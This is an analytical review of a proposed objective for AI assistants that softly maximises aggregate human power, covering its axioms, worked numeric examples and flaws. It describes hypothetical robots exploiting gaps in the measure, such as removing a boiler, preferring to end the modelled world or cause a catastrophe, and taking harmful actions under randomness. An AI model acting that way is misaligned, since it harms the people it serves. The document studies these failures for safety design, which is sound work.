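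They also prove a lower bound on the bystander's loss. Suppose an assistant blocks the hallway five more times than a reference assistant would, and the bystander loses at least 0.4 bits each time but gains at most 0.5 bits from everything else the assistant does differently. The bystander then loses at least 5 × 0.4 − 0.5 = 1.5 bits overall. The bound is correct, but it mostly just adds up assumed losses and gains, and it doesn't predict when an assistant will learn to block hallways.

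As a remedy, Yang and colleagues tested an assistant that maximises the sum of the user's number and the bystander's. In the 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new one increased the bystander's number in 52% and had no significant effect on it in the rest. The bystander also earned more reward, but the user earned significantly less than with the original assistant. They consider this a drawback because the assistant is there for the user, though they add that an assistant that accepts lower reward for the user may fit wider social values better. They also expect the remedy to be difficult to apply with many bystanders, because the assistant would have to know what each of them can do.

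None of these assistants maximised individual power, but doing so would not have prevented the problem, because one person's individual power doesn't measure anyone else's. If the robot maximised the sum of several people's power in bits, it could still take one person's only bit to give someone else slightly more than one. Heitzig and Potham therefore look for a rule that makes such trades harder.

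### From the axioms to the formula

They combine everyone's individual power into present aggregate power as follows:

*P* = −log₂ [sum over *h* of 2^(−*ξ* × *I*(*h*))]

*I*(*h*) is the individual power of person *h*, and *ξ* is the inequality aversion, which must be above 0. In 2025 they picked this function from those that economists commonly use to study inequality, and set *ξ* to 1. In 2026 they derived it from nine axioms:

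- P0 and P1: *P* depends only on how many people have each level of individual power, whoever they are.
- P2: *P* is continuous and rises whenever anyone's power rises.
- P3: If a person has the same power in two situations, that person doesn't affect which of them has the higher *P*.
- P4: Adding a person with unlimited power changes nothing.
- P5: A delay that shrinks all capabilities by the same factor never changes which situation has the higher *P*.
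- P6: Moving power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one raises *P*, provided the first person doesn't end up below the second. This is the Pigou–Dalton principle.
- P7: Some losses to one person are so bad that no gain to an equally powerful person can make up for them.
- P8: If there is only one person, *P* for two unrelated situations together is the sum of *P* for each.

As with a single person's goals, the first axioms lead to a sum, *P* = *F*(sum of *f*(*I*)). P4 requires *f* to approach 0 as a person's power grows. Since *f* must also increase, it is negative for everyone with finite power. Each person therefore adds a negative term to the sum, which gets closer to 0 as they gain options.

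P5 determines the shape of *f*. Individual power is a logarithm, so a delay that shrinks all capabilities by the same factor lowers everyone's power by the same number of bits. Suppose *f* were −1/(1 + *I*). Two people with 1 and 5 bits would together score −0.67, slightly better than two people with 1.9 bits each, who would score −0.69. At *ζ* = 2, a delay that multiplies every capability by 0.84 lowers each person's power by half a bit. The order would then reverse, with the first pair scoring −0.85 and the second −0.83. Up to scaling and added constants, only three kinds of function avoid such reversals: *I* itself, 2^(*ξI*) and −2^(−*ξI*).

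P6 excludes the first two because neither favours an equal distribution. P7 also excludes them because they have no upper limit, so a large enough gain to one person can always make up for another's loss. That leaves −2^(−*ξI*). P8 requires the outer function to be a logarithm.

However, P4 has already excluded the first two functions, because neither approaches a limit as power grows, so P6 and P7 add nothing. This matters for debates about the values behind the formula, because its inequality aversion already follows from treating a person with unlimited power as if they weren't there.

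The derivation has the same gap as the one for individual power, because P5 never applies under strict coverage.

### Ana and Ben

With *ξ* = 1, a person with no choice has a shortfall of 1, and each extra bit of power halves it. The table applies the formula to two people.

| Ana's power | Ben's power | Total bits | Sum of shortfalls | *P* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 1/4 + 1/4 = 0.5 | 1 |
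| 1 | 3 | 4 | 1/2 + 1/8 = 0.625 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 1 + 1/1024 = 1.001 | −0.001 |

The last row has by far the most bits and the lowest score. No amount of power for Ben can make up for Ana having no choice, because her shortfall is 1 and his can't fall below 0. The first two rows have equal totals, but the equal split scores higher. For the same reason, the robot would usually divide money or other resources evenly.

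Smaller trades are still possible. Heitzig and Potham calculated in 2025 that if the robot takes one option from a person who has many, it can compensate by giving two options to someone who has just as many, or five to someone who has twice as many. For example, if Ana has 20 options and Ben has 40, the robot can take one from Ana if it gives Ben five, but not if it gives him four.

The formula doesn't penalise a concentration of power in itself. If Ana and Ben both have 2 bits and Ben rises to 20 bits, or about a million options, *P* rises from 1 to almost 2. Ben's million options lower the score only if they reduce what Ana can do. "Inequality aversion" is therefore a slightly misleading name, because the formula gives priority to people with little power but ignores how far ahead others are.

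Power over other people is a harder case. Suppose Ana and Ben can each choose between two rooms and never make mistakes, and the robot could give Ana a bolt for Ben's door. The bolt would give Ana a third attainable goal, "Ben is shut in his room", and raise her power from 1 bit to 1.58. If her three goals are equally likely, Ben could get to his other room only two-thirds of the time, so at *ζ* = 2 his power would fall from 1 bit to 0.53. *P* would fall from 0 to −0.04, so the robot would slightly prefer to keep the bolt. But if Ana had only one room, the bolt would raise her power from 0 bits to 1 and lower Ben's from 1 bit to 0.32. *P* would rise from −0.58 to −0.38, so the robot would prefer to give her the bolt. Heitzig and Potham write that they have not yet investigated people's ability to influence one another's power.

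### Protecting a person's last choice

In 2025, Heitzig and Potham chose *ξ* = 1 so that the robot would have no reason to take away a person's last choice between two options. If Ana falls from 1 bit of power to 0, her shortfall grows by 1/2. If Ben also has 1 bit, his shortfall is 1/2, so even unlimited power for him could not quite make up for her loss.

This reasoning covers only one other person. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla have 1 bit each, for a total shortfall of 1.5. If Ana falls to 0 and the other two rise to *x* bits each, the total becomes 1 + 2 × 2^(−*x*), which is below 1.5 when *x* is above 2. The robot would therefore take Ana's last choice to give Ben and Carla five options each instead of two. Corollary 4.1 of the 2026 paper shows that gains to *k* others with 1 bit each can't make up for taking one person from 1 bit to 0 if *k* is at most 2^*ξ* − 1. The limit on *k* is 1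 at *ξ* = 1, 3 at *ξ* = 2 and 1,023 at *ξ* = 10.

Heitzig and Potham don't apply the corollary to the whole world. If we do, protecting one person's last choice against eight billion others requires 2^*ξ* − 1 to be at least eight billion, so *ξ* has to be at least about 33.

That figure assumes that everyone else also has 1 bit. People with more power have smaller shortfalls, so their gains count for less. If the others have 10 bits each, *ξ* = 1 protects Ana against 512 of them, and about 3.3 is enough for eight billion. But no value of *ξ* protects Ana's last choice if Ben has no choice (0 bits) and would rise to 2 bits when she falls to 0. *P* doesn't depend on who has which power, so this counts the same as one of them staying at 0 bits and the other rising from 1 bit to 2.

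With *ξ* near 33, the formula gives almost all the weight to the least powerful people. Suppose one person has 1 bit and eight billion have 3 bits each. The robot would rather give the first person another hundred-billionth of a bit than give everyone else unlimited power. With *ξ* close to 0, the formula ranks situations by total bits, as the joint assistant did. Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Vallentyne describe the same two extremes among moral theories in *On the possibility of non-aggregative priority for the worst off*. Utilitarianism ranks outcomes by total or average benefits and gives the worst off no priority. Leximin ranks them first by how the worst-off person fares, then by how the second worst off fares, and so on, which gives the worst off absolute priority.

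No value in between can ensure that a crowd's tiny gains never justify one person's large loss. *The tyranny of non-aggregation versus the tyranny of aggregation in social choices* (2010) proves that any rule whose rankings stay the same when every person is copied equally often either lets tiny gains to enough well-off people outweigh a much larger sacrifice by the worst off, or gives the worst off full priority. *P* is such a rule. At *ξ* = 1, a gain of a hundredth of a bit for each of about 75,000 people with 10 bits would outweigh one person's fall from 1 bit to 0.

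A large *ξ* also magnifies errors in the power estimates. Suppose Ana has four open rooms and a *β_h* of 2, but the robot assumes her *β_h* is 5. It then estimates her power at 1.94 bits instead of 1.02. At *ξ* = 1, this error roughly halves her shortfall, and with it the weight of anything that happens to her. At *ξ* = 33, it divides her weight by more than a billion, so the robot would probably devote itself to whoever its model underestimated. The list of goals can also distort the estimates. If it describes each of Ana's goals in four ways and each of Ben's in one, Ana appears to have 2 extra bits, and at *ξ* = 1 her losses count only a quarter as much as they should.

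Heitzig and Potham admit that their level of inequality aversion may seem extreme, and defend it with the idea of minimal individual rights, which also comes from welfare economics. The comparison isn't very convincing. People usually expect a right to hold however many others would gain from violating it, but at *ξ* = 1 the loss of Ana's last choice can be outweighed by gains to two other people, though not by gains to one. A designer who wanted a real right could forbid the robot to take anyone below 1 bit. This would break P2, which requires *P* to change continuously, and the robot would need another rule for cases where it can't avoid harming someone.

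The mathematics does not determine how large *ξ* should be. *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) discusses using such formulas to align AI systems with society as a whole, and warns that imposing a bad one will do harm even with good intentions.

### When people are born or die

So far the number of people has stayed the same. If *n* people have *I* bits each, the shortfalls add up to *n* × 2^(−*ξI*), and the formula becomes:

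*P* = *ξI* − log₂ *n*

Two people with 2 bits each get 2 − 1 = 1 at *ξ* = 1, as in the table. Whenever the population doubles, *P* falls by 1, so at *ξ* = 1 everyone would need twice as many options to keep the score the same. Eight billion people with 10 bits each, or about a thousand options, score −22.9, which is lower than the score of 0 for one person alone in the world with no choices.

Adding a person lowers the score unless their power is unlimited, because anyone with limited power has some shortfall. This follows directly from axiom P4.

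A death raises the score if the robot drops the dead person from the sum. When Ana has 1 bit and Ben has 3, *P* is 0.68. If Ana dies, *P* rises to 3. The robot would gain most from the death of the least powerful person, whom the formula is supposed to protect. Dividing the sum by the number of people would make *P* independent of population size when everyone has equal power, but Ana's death would still raise *P*, from 1.68 to 3.

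The designer could instead keep counting dead people, with 0 bits each. Ana's death would then lower *P* from 0.68 to −0.17. This would fit Heitzig and Potham's model, which has a fixed set of people. But their formula for individual power doesn't automatically give a dead person 0 bits, because a goal such as "the garden is in bloom" can be attained after the person's death. In the version where every state is a goal, a person who dies with ten time steps left in the model could have about 3.5 bits, like someone shut in a room. The designer would have to set the value to 0 by hand.

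Even then, the robot would place a very high value on preventing deaths. At *ξ* = 1, the death of a person with 10 bits adds almost 1 to the sum, while halving the options of someone else with 10 bits adds only 1/1024. The robot would therefore halve the options of up to 1,022 people to prevent one death. That might be right in an epidemic, but many people would object to it as a general rule.

If a person enters the sum at birth, the robot has a reason to prevent births, especially of children who would have few options. If the sum instead includes possible future people from the start, at 0 bits until they are born, every birth of a person who will have some power raises *P*, so the robot has a reason to bring about as many of these births as it can. Heitzig and Potham also give a version that combines each person's power over a lifetime before combining different people, but it still adds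 up shortfalls over a set of people that somebody has to define.

Both papers say that problems of population ethics, and of identifying who counts as human, may arise in very large contexts. The formula already has these problems with two people and one death. Who counts as human also depends on the robot's world model, not only on the definition. If the model does not classify someone as a person, or omits them, *P* rises just as it would if they had died.

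### The power of groups

Some goals need several people. Suppose Ana wants to move a piano upstairs and can carry it only with Ben's help. The formula for her attainment capability averages Ben's behaviour over all his possible goals. If he has four equally likely goals and only one of them leads him to help, her capability is 0.25. At *ζ* = 2, this adds only 0.06 to a sum in which a goal she is certain to attain counts as 1. If Ana and Ben each have two rooms they can always reach, a wall that stopped them from carrying the piano together would reduce each person's power by only 0.04 bits, even though without the wall they could be certain of moving it if they agreed to.

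In a footnote to the 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham suggest measuring the power of groups as well. A group would have its own set of collective goals and an attainment capability for each. *P* would combine the power of all groups, including groups of one. The wall would prevent the pair from attaining a goal that it could otherwise attain with certainty, so the robot would have more reason not to build it. The same idea could cover a neighbourhood that wants to close a street to cars, or voters who want to change a law.

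The number of possible groups grows very quickly with the number of people. Three people can form seven groups, ten people can form 1,023, and 33 people can form more than eight billion. A designer would have to choose which groups to include, and leaving out a minority's association would hide its losses from the robot. Someone would also have to decide what a group's goals are when its members disagree, and how well they would coordinate if they tried.

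Adding groups to the formula would not necessarily give them much influence on the robot's choices, either. A group that can do everything its members can do separately has at least as much power as any one of them. It usually has more, which makes its shortfall smaller, so the formula gives it less weight. Suppose Ana and Ben have 1 bit of power each and can attain 16 goals together, which is 4 bits. At *ξ* = 1, taking away half of their collective goals adds 1/16 to the sum, while taking away either person's only choice adds 1/2.

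## Combining power over time and choosing actions

Present aggregate power, *P*, covers a single moment. A robot that maximised *P* at the next step alone would have no reason to stop the key from rusting. Heitzig and Potham therefore combine *P* over all later moments, and over the different ways things could turn out, into long-term power:

*L* = −log₂ [average over histories of (sum over *u* of *γ_r*^*u* × 2^(−*η* × *P_u*))^*ρ*]

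A history is one possible course of events, and *P_u* is the value of present aggregate power *u* steps from now. The average weights each history by its probability, given how the robot and the people act. The robot's discount factor, *γ_r*, sets how heavily later moments count, *η* is its aversion to uneven power over time, and *ρ* is its aversion to uncertainty.

### From one moment to a history

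If the robot knows which history will follow, each moment adds a penalty of 2^(−*ηP*), and later penalties count for less. The table shows three histories of two moments each, with *γ_r* = 0.9 and *η* = *ρ* = 1.

| Power at the two moments | Sum of penalties | *L* |
|---|---|---|
| 2, then 2 | 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.475 | 1.07 |
| 3, then 1 | 0.125 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.575 | 0.80 |
| 1, then 3 | 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.125 = 0.6125 | 0.71 |

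All three histories contain four bits in total. The one that spreads them evenly scores highest, and of the other two, the one with more power at the start scores higher.

The derivation is similar to the one for *P*. If two histories have the same power at some moment, that moment must not affect which history ranks higher, and this again leads to a sum. Adding the same moment to the start of both histories must not reverse their order either. A result by the economist Tjalling Koopmans then implies that the weight of a moment changes by a constant factor at each step, and an axiom called impatience makes that factor less than 1. Invariance to delays leaves three possible functions of *P*. Heitzig and Potham say they choose the one with a positive *η* so that the robot evens out power over time. However, their axiom T4 already excludes the other two, because it requires that adding a final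 moment in which everyone has unlimited power changes nothing.

The two versions of the proposal allow different values of *η*. Suppose Ana and Ben each have one moment with 1 bit and one with 2 bits, *ξ* is 1, and we ignore discounting. At *η* = 1, if they take turns having 2 bits, the penalty is 0.75 at each moment. If they both have 2 bits at the same moment, the penalties are 1 and 0.5. Both add up to 1.5, so the robot is indifferent. In 2025, Heitzig and Potham wanted the robot to prefer taking turns, so they required *η* to be above 1 and used 1.1 in their simulation. The 2026 version allows any positive value, and below 1 the robot would prefer Ana and Ben to have their 2 bits at the same moment.

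The discount factor determines how much disruption the robot will accept for a lasting improvement. Suppose a person has 2 bits, and the robot could renovate the house to give them 3 bits permanently, but they would have no choices during the work. At *γ_r* = 0.9, the robot would accept one time step of this but not two. At *γ_r* = 0.99, it would accept up to 15.

How far ahead these figures reach depends on how long a step is. If a step lasts one minute and *γ_r* is 0.99, a step 24 hours from now counts about one two-millionth as much as the present one. *L* is therefore "long-term" only if the designer chooses *γ_r* to fit the length of a step.

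### Uncertain outcomes

Suppose there is only one moment to consider, with an even chance that the human has 1 bit or 3 bits of power. The average penalty is (0.5 + 0.125)/2 = 0.3125, so *L* is 1.68. A guaranteed 2 bits would score 2, so the robot would give up as much as 0.32 bits of power on average to remove the uncertainty.

This way of allowing for risk is well established and is called the entropic risk measure. *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, 2023) shows that it is roughly the average minus a multiple of the variance. At *ρ* = 1 with power in bits, the multiple is about 0.35. The average in the example is 2 and the variance is 1, so the approximation gives 1.65.

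Unlike the sign of *η*, the sign of *ρ* is a choice. The axioms for uncertainty also allow the robot to take the plain average over histories, which would score the example at 2, or to prefer gambles. Heitzig and Potham choose a positive *ρ* because they want the robot to reduce uncertainty.

They single out *ρ* = 1 for a computational reason. At this value, the total expected penalty from a state, *D*(*s*) = 2^(−*L*(*s*)), satisfies:

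*D*(*s*) = 2^(−*ηP*(*s*)) + *γ_r* × average over *s′* of *D*(*s′*)

This is equation 7 of the 2026 paper with the signs reversed. In a final state, only the first term remains. If a person has 2 bits now and an even chance of 1 or 3 bits at the next and final moment, *D* is 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.3125 = 0.53, and *L* is 0.91. The robot can start from the final states and work backwards, as it does for attainment capabilities.

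With any other *ρ*, the better option can depend on the penalties so far, which the next state doesn't record. Suppose *ρ* is 2, and the agent can give the person either 2 bits for certain at the next and last moment, or a 60% chance of 5 bits and a 40% chance of 1 bit. The certain option gives the higher *L* if the person has 2 bits now, but the gamble does if they have no choices now. Heitzig and Potham's rule for choosing actions is based on *L* only from the next state onwards, so it would favour the certain option in both cases.

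Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz describe the usual remedy, which is to extend the state. *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) explains that the extended state also stores the reward accumulated so far. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) describes another approach, which tracks the whole distribution of total rewards and can optimise some non-linear objectives exactly. Other values of *ρ* therefore require more computation, but may still be feasible.

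Fixing *ρ* at 1 has a drawback, because *η* then controls both the robot's caution about risk and its aversion to uneven power over time. At *η* = 2 and *ρ* = 1, an even chance of 1 or 3 bits is worth the same as a certain 1.46 bits, as it is at *η* = 1 and *ρ* = 2. A designer who wants to make the robot more cautious about risk must also make it more averse to uneven power over time.

### The incentive to end early

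The formula has a serious flaw, which follows directly from it but which Heitzig and Potham don't discuss. Every further moment adds a penalty, however much power people have in it. A history that stops after one moment at 2 bits has a total penalty of 0.25 and scores 2, while one with two moments at 2 bits scores only 1.07. Even if the second moment had 10 bits, the longer history would score slightly less than 2.

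The flaw comes from axiom T4, under which adding a final moment of unlimited power for everyone does not change how good a history is. A history that stops is therefore as good as one that continues with everyone all-powerful from then on.

This could lead the robot to prefer a catastrophe. Suppose one person will keep 2 bits permanently. At *γ_r* = 0.9, the penalties add up to 0.25/(1 − 0.9) = 2.5. If an event takes away all the person's choices and the model ends there, the penalty is only 1, so the robot would cause the event. It would refrain only if the person could otherwise expect to keep more than 3.3 bits. At *γ_r* = 0.99, the threshold rises to 6.6 bits, so giving more weight to the future makes the problem worse.

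Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, proved a similar result about an idealised agent that knows its environment perfectly. The agent avoids actions that lead to its certain death if its rewards are never negative, but seeks such actions if its rewards are always negative. For this agent, dying is equivalent to entering a permanent state with a reward of 0. Heitzig and Potham's robot in effect receives a reward of −2^(−*ηP*) at each moment, which is always negative, so it has a reason to seek the end of the modelled world. Its own destruction doesn't stop the negative rewards if the model continues to track the people.

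Designers must therefore model a catastrophe as lasting powerlessness, not as the end of the model. If the person in the example has 0 bits at every later moment, the penalties add up to 10 instead of 1, and the robot avoids the event. Heitzig and Potham do this in an example where a person can take a pill that causes a permanent coma, which they model as a state that repeats forever with 0 bits each time. But their general framework assumes a finite model without loops, so every history ends. A designer could make all histories equally long, or treat each final state as permanent by dividing its penalty by 1 − *γ_r*.

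Ordinary endings need the same care. In one of the 2025 examples, a robot can ask a person to confirm an order before carrying it out, and the model ends when the robot obeys. Heitzig and Potham write that a robot that gives weight to later power will ask more often, because the person then keeps the decision for longer. This holds if the final state counts as permanent. If the final state counts only once, each round of questions adds another penalty, which gives the robot a reason to ask less.

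*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes a different way to remove incentives to change a history's length. Cullen and colleagues train agents to have preferences only between histories of the same length and to choose randomly among the available lengths, so that they don't resist shutdown. This makes sense for how long an agent itself keeps running, but it would be a poor solution here because the robot would be neutral about whether people's future continued.

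### People first or lifetimes first

The formula for *L* combines power across people at each moment and then across time. In an appendix, Heitzig and Potham also give a version that reverses this order. It first computes a lifetime score for each person and then combines these scores using *ξ*. This version can use a separate discount factor for each person, based for instance on life expectancy.

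If *ξ*, *η* and *ρ* are all 1 and everyone has the same discount factor, the order makes no difference, because both versions add up the same penalties. For other values it can matter a lot. Suppose *ξ* is 2, *η* and *ρ* are 1, and we ignore discounting. Ana starts with 3 bits of power and Ben with 1. In one history they swap power levels at the second of two moments, and in another they don't. Combining people first gives both histories the same score, because *P* doesn't depend on who has how much power. Combining lifetimes first gives 0.36 if they swap and −0.09 if they don't.

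With the people-first order, the robot can't distinguish a permanent underclass from an arrangement in which people take turns having little power. That seems a real disadvantage for a measure designed to protect the least powerful.

Heitzig and Potham give four reasons they call pragmatic for combining power across people first anyway. This order gives a figure for humanity's power at one moment, which is useful for comparing generations or comparing people with AI systems. It lets designers treat each moment's penalty as an ordinary reward for learning. It makes power easier to use as a constraint. It is also more common in the economics of growth and climate change, although welfare philosophers tend to prefer the other order. The computational advantage is substantial, because the step-by-step formula works for any *ξ* and *η*. If power were combined over each person's lifetime first,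 with *ξ* = 2, the robot would also have to keep track of how badly off each person had been so far.

### Soft maximisation

For each action, the robot calculates *Q*, the long-term human power it expects from the next state onwards. If the next state is certain, *Q* is the *L* of that state. Otherwise, the robot averages the penalties 2^(−*L*) over the possible next states and converts the result back to bits. It then chooses each action with probability proportional to 2^(*β_r* × *Q*).

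This is the Boltzmann rule from the model of human choice, with 2 in place of *e*. At *β_r* = 1, an action with a 1-bit advantage is twice as likely as its alternative. The 2025 simulation uses *β_r* = 5, which makes it 32 times as likely.

Randomness lets the robot explore and improve its world model, but its main purpose is safety. A robot that fully maximises an imperfect measure may ruin whatever the measure omits. Suppose the robot could give a person who never makes mistakes a fifth room by removing the boiler from the boiler room. If the list of goals doesn't mention warmth, this raises the person's power by 0.32 bits, so a robot that fully maximised *L* would certainly do it.

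If the only alternative was to leave the boiler alone, a soft maximiser would still do it about 75% of the time at *β_r* = 5 and 56% of the time at *β_r* = 1. If the opportunity came up again every day, the robot would probably do it within a few days in either case. Softness makes the robot exploit a gap in the measure less consistently, but it doesn't help the robot detect the gap.

Softness also creates dangers, because the robot sometimes takes actions that it correctly rates as bad. Suppose an action would permanently remove all the choices of a person who would otherwise keep 3 bits. At *β_r* = 5, the robot is 32,768 times as likely to leave the person alone as to take that action. A robot that faced this choice once a minute would still take the action after about 23 days on average.

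The risk grows with the number of bad actions. If one good action has a 1-bit advantage over each of 32 bad ones, a robot with *β_r* = 5 chooses the good one only half the time. With 1,000 bad actions, it does so 3% of the time. A robot that writes messages has far more options, since there are about 2⁹⁴ strings of 20 letters. A single good message would need an advantage of about 19 bits to be chosen half the time. The result also depends on how the designer lists the actions, since listing one harmful action in ten ways makes it ten times as likely. Starting from a default policy that rarely does anything dangerous, and multiplying its probabilities by 2^(*β_r* × *Q*), would help with both problems. However, someone would have to supply a default policy that was already fairly safe.

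Adding more people to the model weakens the protection of each one. Suppose 1,000 people have 3 bits each, and an action would permanently take away all of one person's choices. With *ξ* = *η* = 1, this raises the total penalty by only 0.7%, or 0.01 bits. At *β_r* = 5, the robot would choose the action 49% of the time if the only alternative was to do nothing. *β_r* would have to be about 500 to make the odds 32 to 1 against the action. But the robot would then maximise almost perfectly in decisions that affect everybody, where an error in the measure could do the most damage. No single *β_r* seems suitable for both kinds of decision.

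A similar dilution affects power losses that are far away in time. An action that causes the loss and one that avoids it have the same penalties until the loss happens, and these make the difference between the actions relatively smaller. Heitzig and Potham write that their rule also discourages disempowerment in the far future, because a delay that shrinks all capabilities alike doesn't change the odds between actions. Their argument holds for slower progress towards goals, but not for a power loss that comes later. If a person with 3 bits would lose all their choices after 50 steps, then at *γ_r* = 0.9 and *β_r* = 5 the robot would be only 1.2 times as likely to avoid this as to cause it. At *γ_r* = 0.99, it would be almost 4,000 times as likely.

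Heitzig and Potham acknowledge some of the difficulty in an example where a robot opens boxes of switches, and a growing share of the switches would destroy the world. A robot with a low *β_r* expects to make more mistakes, so it has a reason to stop opening boxes earlier, but it is also more likely to open another one by accident. They suggest using a low *β_r* to estimate how dangerous a situation is and a higher one to choose the action. This would make the robot careful about entering situations where a mistake would be disastrous. It would not protect the boiler, since the robot doesn't count removing it as a mistake.

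### Power as a constraint on other tasks

Heitzig and Potham also suggest using human power as a constraint on an agent, rather than as the quantity it maximises. The agent would do ordinary tasks for somebody, perhaps by learning what that person wants, as in an assistance game. If the person asks for the study, the robot can open it, but it can't brick up the kitchen to get there faster.

The simplest constraint would forbid any action that lowers *L*, but it may be impossible to satisfy. If a storm is about to block the road, for example, people will lose some power whatever the robot does. Heitzig and Potham propose a version that compares the future with the present (equation 34). An action is permissible if:

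average over *s′* of *D*(*s′*) ≤ 2^(−*ηP*(*s*)) / (1 − *γ_r*)

The right-hand side is the total penalty if power stayed at its present level forever. For one person with 2 bits and *γ_r* = 0.9, this total is 2.5. An action that leads to a permanent 3 bits has a penalty of 1.25, so it is permissible, while one that leads to a permanent 1 bit has a penalty of 5 and is not permissible. This version can also be impossible to satisfy when a loss of power is unavoidable, so the robot would still need a rule for choosing the least harmful action.

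Averaging allows more risk than a designer might expect. An action with a 10% chance of permanent powerlessness and a 90% chance of a permanent 3 bits of power has an expected penalty of 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1.25 = 2.125, so the constraint permits it. With these two outcomes, the constraint permits up to a one-in-seven chance of permanent powerlessness.

The incentive to end early also creates a loophole here. The right-hand side is calculated as if the present level lasts forever, but *D* includes no penalties after the model ends. If only one moment remains, the robot may take away up to 3.3 bits when *γ_r* is 0.9, and up to 6.6 bits when it is 0.99. Treating final states as permanent closes this loophole too.

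A constraint has an important advantage over soft maximisation. The robot gains nothing by raising the measure beyond the limit, so it has no reason to remove the boiler just to add a fifth room. It would have a reason if its task were to find storage space, because it would then look for any action that serves the task and passes the test, including actions that pass only because the measure omits something. The constraint's safety therefore depends on the robot's task and how hard the robot pursues it.

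Under this constraint, as with the penalties for side effects, the existing situation counts as good enough, so the robot may leave a locked door locked. The constraint also applies to aggregate power, so it doesn't protect any particular person. With 1,000 people at 3 bits each and *ξ* = *η* = 1, the robot could take away all of one person's choices if it gave everybody else another hundredth of a bit. A designer could avoid this by applying the constraint to each person separately, but with so many people, almost any action would make somebody slightly less powerful, so the robot might not be allowed to do anything.

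## What an agent with this objective would do

Heitzig and Potham predict how a robot would behave if it softly maximised long-term human power. Propositions 7 to 10 of their 2026 paper cover how many options the robot offers, when it asks for confirmation, whether it makes promises, and whether it lets the person switch it off, each in a situation with one person. They only conjecture the rest, such as how the robot would treat social norms and whether it would deceive people, but the supplement to the 2025 paper contains small worked examples of most of these.

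### How many options to offer

Suppose the robot can offer a person any number of options, each of which attains a different goal. The person makes Boltzmann choices, so every extra option is also an extra way to go wrong. According to Proposition 7, the number of options that gives the person the most power is:

*k* ≈ (*e*^*β_h* − 1) / (*ζ* − 1)

At *ζ* = 2, a person with a *β_h* of 2 has the most power with about 6 options, and a person with a *β_h* of 3 has the most with about 19. With six options, the first person has 1.09 bits of power. With a hundred, they would pick the one they want only 7% of the time and have −1.05 bits, which is less than if they had no choice. Channel-capacity empowerment does not account for these mistakes, so a robot that maximised it would keep adding options.

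With six options, this person picks the right one only 60% of the time, and the person with 19 options does so 53% of the time. At the best menu size, the success rate is close to (*ζ* − 1)/*ζ*, or one half at *ζ* = 2, unless the person chooses almost at random. So if someone gets better at choosing, the robot adds options until they are wrong about half the time again. A designer who wanted a 90% success rate would need a *ζ* of about 10, and the robot would then give a person with a *β_h* of 2 no choice.

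The menu also grows exponentially with the robot's estimate of *β_h*. If the robot estimates 5 but the true value is 2, it offers 147 options, and the person finds the right one 5% of the time.

The proposition covers only menus that show every option at once. If the robot instead sorts eight options into three successive choices between two branches, a person with a *β_h* of 2 gets the option they want 61% of the time, ignoring discounting. Their power is 1.60 bits, compared with 1.09 bits for the best single menu. So the robot has a reason to organise options as well as limit them, which seems a more useful result than the formula itself.

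### Asking before acting

In the menu model, a wrong choice is final, but in Proposition 8 the robot can check first. A person wants either task A or task B done, and orders the wrong one 10% of the time. The robot decides in advance how often it will ask for confirmation. If the person contradicts themselves, they start over. Each order and each answer takes one time step, and *γ_h* is 0.99.

Asking more questions makes mistakes rarer but delays the task. The table shows the person's attainment capability for the task they want, as calculated in the two papers.

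| Questions asked | Chance of the wrong task | Capability, 2026 | Capability, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| 1 | 1.2% | 0.964 | 0.984 |
| 2 | 0.14% | 0.958 | 0.988 |
| 3 | 0.02% | 0.941 | 0.980 |

The robot asks once in the 2026 version and twice in the 2025 version, only because the two versions discount the first round differently. In the 2026 version, a first round with one order and one question counts as two steps of delay, so Heitzig and Potham multiply the capability by 0.99². In the 2025 version, they discounted only the rounds after a failed one, so questions in the first round added no discount. The newer version fits the definition of attainment capability better, since the person has to wait for the first round too.

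In the 2026 version, the number of questions the robot asks rises with the person's error rate and then falls. It asks none if the person errs 1% of the time, one at 10% and two at 30%. At 50% it asks none, because the answers would be as random as the order. It asks more questions if the person is patient, with three at *γ_h* = 0.9999 and a 10% error rate.

Both calculations assume that each answer is independent of the person's original order, but many people confirm automatically. If the person always says yes, a question catches no mistakes and only takes time. Asking then lowers the capability from 0.891 to 0.882, so the robot should act at once. A robot that wrongly assumed independent answers would keep asking and overestimate how much safer its questions made it.

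The proposition also sets the robot's own discount factor to zero, so the robot ignores everything after the task. It would ask as often before switching on a lamp as before knocking down a wall. A robot that gave weight to later power should ask more often if final states count as permanent, but Heitzig and Potham don't calculate how much more.

### Promises and labelled buttons

To respond to orders at all, the robot has to let people know what their actions will make it do. In Heitzig and Potham's example, the robot can do task A or task B, and the person has two buttons. The robot has three kinds of choice, and at *ζ* = 2 they give the person different amounts of power:

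- If the robot simply does one of the tasks, the person can attain one goal, which is 0 bits.
- If it waits for a press but keeps its plan for each button secret, the person has to guess. Each goal has a capability of 0.5, which gives −1 bit.
- If it labels the buttons and commits itself to the labels, a person who never errs has 1 bit, and a person with a *β_h* of 2 has 0.63 bits.

The robot therefore labels the buttons, without needing to know which task the person wants. But if the person would press the right button less than 71% of the time (a *β_h* below 0.88), the robot prefers to pick a task itself. The same preference for reliability could lead it to lock one of two rooms.

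Proposition 9 generalises the example to a person who never errs and a robot that can commit itself to any complete policy. Heitzig and Potham claim that the robot does best to commit immediately to the policy it would have followed without committing. The two buttons are a counterexample. If the person has no idea what the buttons do, the robot's best secret plan is to ignore the buttons and always do task A, because responding to the person's guesses gives −1 bit. Committing to that plan leaves the person with 0 bits, while committing to do what the labels say gives them 1 bit.

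The proof establishes the weaker claim that announcing a plan is never worse than following the same plan in secret. The best commitment is therefore at least as good as none, so the practical conclusion still holds, but the robot has to search for a good plan to announce.

Heitzig and Potham describe one way to search for a policy for each button when there are more goals than buttons. The robot sorts the goals into one group per button, finds the policy that serves each group best, moves each goal to the button that now serves it best, and repeats. The result is something like a set of standard services, and a person with an unusual goal gets the closest one.

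In the model, a commitment removes every other action from the robot's options. A promise from a real AI system would have this effect only if something enforced it and people believed it was enforced.

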